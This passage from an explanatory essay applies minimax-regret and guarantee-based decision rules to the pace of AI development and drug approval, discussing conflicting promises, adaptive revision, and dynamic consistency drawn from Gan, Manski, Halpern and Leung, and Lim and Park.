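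His policy also relies on early safety research continuing to protect much stronger models. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, a year-long pause lowers risk most when it starts in month 9 rather than at the beginning.

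But a regulator who has promised a ceiling can't always wait for the best moment to pause. At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's ceiling after about 13 months, so a pause that starts later is too late to keep the promise. A late pause may also add to the danger, because the laboratory is already operating a dangerous model. With the usual amount of safety research, each month of pausing lowers the total hazard at the start but raises it after about month 16.

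### When the promises conflict

If no rule can guarantee both the risk ceiling and the deadline, requiring both gives the regulator no recommendation. Gan says that the regulator then has to relax one of them, improve the safety research or make the final model less dangerous. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, a rule that slows development to stay under the ceiling delays AI by 25 months, and at a quarter of the fitted value the delay is 52 months. The regulator can instead fix the share of compute for each use, so that the dates don't depend on how well safety research works, although the risk still does. One such rule delays AI by exactly a year, but if safety research achieves nothing, it raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points because the laboratory spends longer operating each dangerous model.

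Minimax regret still gives an answer when the regulator's promises conflict, as long as she can measure gains and losses on one scale. Suppose she promises a gain of at least 5 if AI is safe and a loss of at most 5 if it is dangerous, with the same gain of 10x and loss of 40x² as before. The first promise requires a pace of at least 0.5, and the second requires a pace of at most 0.35. Minimax regret gives a pace of 0.39, which breaks both promises because the gain is only 3.9 and the loss is 6.1.

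Minimax regret can also lead her to break promises that she could have kept. If she promises a gain of only 2, any pace from 0.2 to 0.35 keeps her promises, but minimax regret still picks 0.39. To avoid this, she can first exclude every pace that breaks a promise and then minimize the largest regret among the rest, which gives 0.35. Gan's exercise with 13 safety technologies combined limits and regret in this way.

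A regulator who relies on a guarantee restricts services more than she needs to when conditions turn out better than she feared. If she plans for a productivity of 0.69 and the true figure is 1, customers lose 13 percent of five-year services, when a loss of 4.1 percent would have been enough to keep both promises. The extra safety research lowers the risk from 8 to 2 percent, but she can't use the guarantee to decide whether this justifies the lost services. She could compare the two using minimax regret, but she would first have to say how many services she would give up to reduce the risk by a percentage point.

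Many people will still prefer the guarantee when the possible loss is as large as extinction and nobody could later repair it. A government can explain a ceiling on monthly risk more easily than a maximum regret, and outsiders can at least argue about whether a company has stayed under it. The ceiling is much harder to check than the deadline, because assessors can see when a model is finished but can't observe the hazard.

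### Revising the pace as evidence arrives

A pace chosen by minimax regret can be revised later. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposes applying the rule again to each new group of patients, using what doctors know by then. He calls this the adaptive minimax-regret rule, and the resulting policy is *adaptive diversification*.

In the earlier example, a new drug might cure between 10 fewer and 15 more patients in every hundred than the old one, so 60 percent of the first group get it. If that group's results rule out anything worse than 5 fewer cures, 75 percent of the next group get it. If later results show that the new drug cures at least one more patient in every hundred, everyone gets it. If they show between 4 fewer cures and 1 more, the share falls to 20 percent.

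Manski's proposal to cap sales of new drugs in the United States applies this idea. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007), he suggests that companies sell a limited amount of a drug while long trials continue, until the Food and Drug Administration has enough evidence for a final decision. In the published version (Manski, 2009), he argues that patients would get useful drugs earlier and companies would have a reason to run longer studies. Longer studies could limit problems like those with Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

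A regulator could revise the pace of AI development in the same way. With a break-even probability of 20 percent and a risk between 5 and 40 percent, the minimax-regret pace was 0.43. If new evidence lowered the upper bound to 30 percent, the pace would rise to 0.6. If it instead raised the lower bound to 15 percent, the pace would fall to 0.2.

But regulators can learn much less about AI by slowing its development than they can about a drug by partially approving it. Patients still on the old drug show what would have happened without the new one, and their results arrive at the same time. If the world develops AI at half speed, there is no second world to compare it with. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug, whereas a regulator who slows AI development still has to live with the models and methods that already exist.

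Waiting can reveal how existing models behave over long use, which harms take time to appear, and how quickly researchers find and fix faults. It might also narrow the range for safety productivity, which Gan considers the most valuable thing to measure. If evidence ruled out values below 1, instead of only those below 0.69, keeping both promises would mean giving up 4.1 percent of services over five years instead of 13 percent.

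Waiting can't show how a much more capable model would behave if nobody has built one. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, partly because people learned so much about AI's benefits and dangers from continued development. Like Gans's case for faster adoption, this argument is fair only while mistakes are survivable, and it weakens as models approach the level at which a mistake could be irreversible.

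Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose the monthly risk of catastrophe at full speed is equally likely to be zero or 1 percent, and developing at half speed halves it. After two years at half speed without a catastrophe, the probability that AI is dangerous has fallen only from 50 to 47 percent. If AI is dangerous, those two years carried an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator who allowed faster development after each year without a catastrophe would be acting on poorly supported optimism, which a quota is meant to prevent.

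### Plans that the planner later abandons

Applying minimax regret again can change a plan even when nobody has learned anything new. In the earlier example, adding acceleration to the options changed the choice from pausing to continuing. Now suppose the planner can accelerate only by ordering huge new data centers this year. If she doesn't order them, she will choose next year between continuing and pausing.

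| Plan | Welfare if safe | Welfare if dangerous | Largest regret this year | Largest regret next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 16 | −30 | 30 | No longer possible |
| Don't accelerate, then continue | 10 | −12 | 12 | 12 |
| Don't accelerate, then pause | 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 |

This year, a planner using minimax regret plans to forgo acceleration now and continue next year. Next year, acceleration is no longer possible, so the largest regret of pausing falls to 10 and she pauses instead. An expected-utility planner wouldn't change her mind in this way.

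The 1.3-year pause from the example about pause length is also unstable. When it ends, the planner still doesn't know whether waiting makes AI safer. If she applies the rule again, ignoring the time already spent, she extends the pause by about seven months, and then by about four more. If she keeps doing this, the total pause approaches 3.2 years, the best length if waiting works, even though she has no new evidence that it does.

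Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, propose that the planner keep measuring regret against options she has already given up. Next year she then still compares pausing with acceleration, so the largest regret of pausing stays at 16 and she continues as planned. The 1.3-year pause ends on time for the same reason. Halpern and Leung prove that this always prevents such reversals if the planner learns nothing new. They also explain why a student who measures regret only against what she can still do may put off studying for an exam every day. In their example, she stops procrastinating once she also counts the days she has lost.

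Many decision theorists would object that it is irrational to care about options that no longer exist. A planner who agrees can instead predict what she will do later and plan around it, a remedy that *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes as standard. In the table, she knows that she will pause next year if she doesn't accelerate now. She is therefore choosing between accelerating, with a largest regret of 30, and pausing next year, with a largest regret of 16. She decides not to accelerate and expects to pause. Both remedies make her consistent, but this one leads her to pause, while the earlier one leads her to continue.

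Halpern and Leung show that when new evidence arrives, keeping old options on the list is no longer enough to make the planner's choices consistent. Her set of credible probabilities must also meet a condition, a simple version of which resembles *rectangularity*. Roughly, if she considers some probabilities credible for what the evidence will be, and others credible for the danger after each possible result, she must also accept every combination of them. Halpern and Leung concede that rectangularity often fails in practice.

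A rule that looks good before a trial can also look absurd afterwards. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss an example from Jörg Stoye in which an old treatment works for 550 of 1,000 patients and a new one for 99 of 100. Most doctors would choose the new treatment, since it worked for 99 percent of patients instead of 55. But the minimax-regret rule for this kind of trial subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number of successes, and selects the treatment with the higher result. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule selects the old treatment.

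The rule is designed for the worst case, which in a trial of this size is a difference of only about 2.3 percentage points between the treatments. Once the observed difference is 44 points, there is little reason to worry about that case. The example is extreme, because the rule is designed for trials that assign each patient by coin toss, and coin tosses would practically never put 1,000 of 1,100 patients in one group. But in Lim and Park's simulations of 1,000-patient trials with fair coin tosses, the rule still sometimes kept the old treatment when a standard statistical test favored the new one, mainly when success rates were close to 0 or 100 percent.

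A government could face the same problem if it announced in advance how safety tests would determine the pace of AI. Lim and Park suggest that the planner decide beforehand which states she would still consider credible after each possible result, and minimize her largest regret over only those states. In the medical example, the new treatment is better in every state that fits the data, so she chooses it. To evaluate the whole plan in advance, she averages these largest regrets using a probability for each result, but she doesn't need probabilities for the states.

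Those probabilities don't affect what she does after any result she considered possible. They would matter if she had to decide whether to wait for the evidence, for instance by pausing AI development for a year to run more tests. Someone who can't say how likely AI is to be dangerous may find it just as hard to say how likely a new test is to find a problem.
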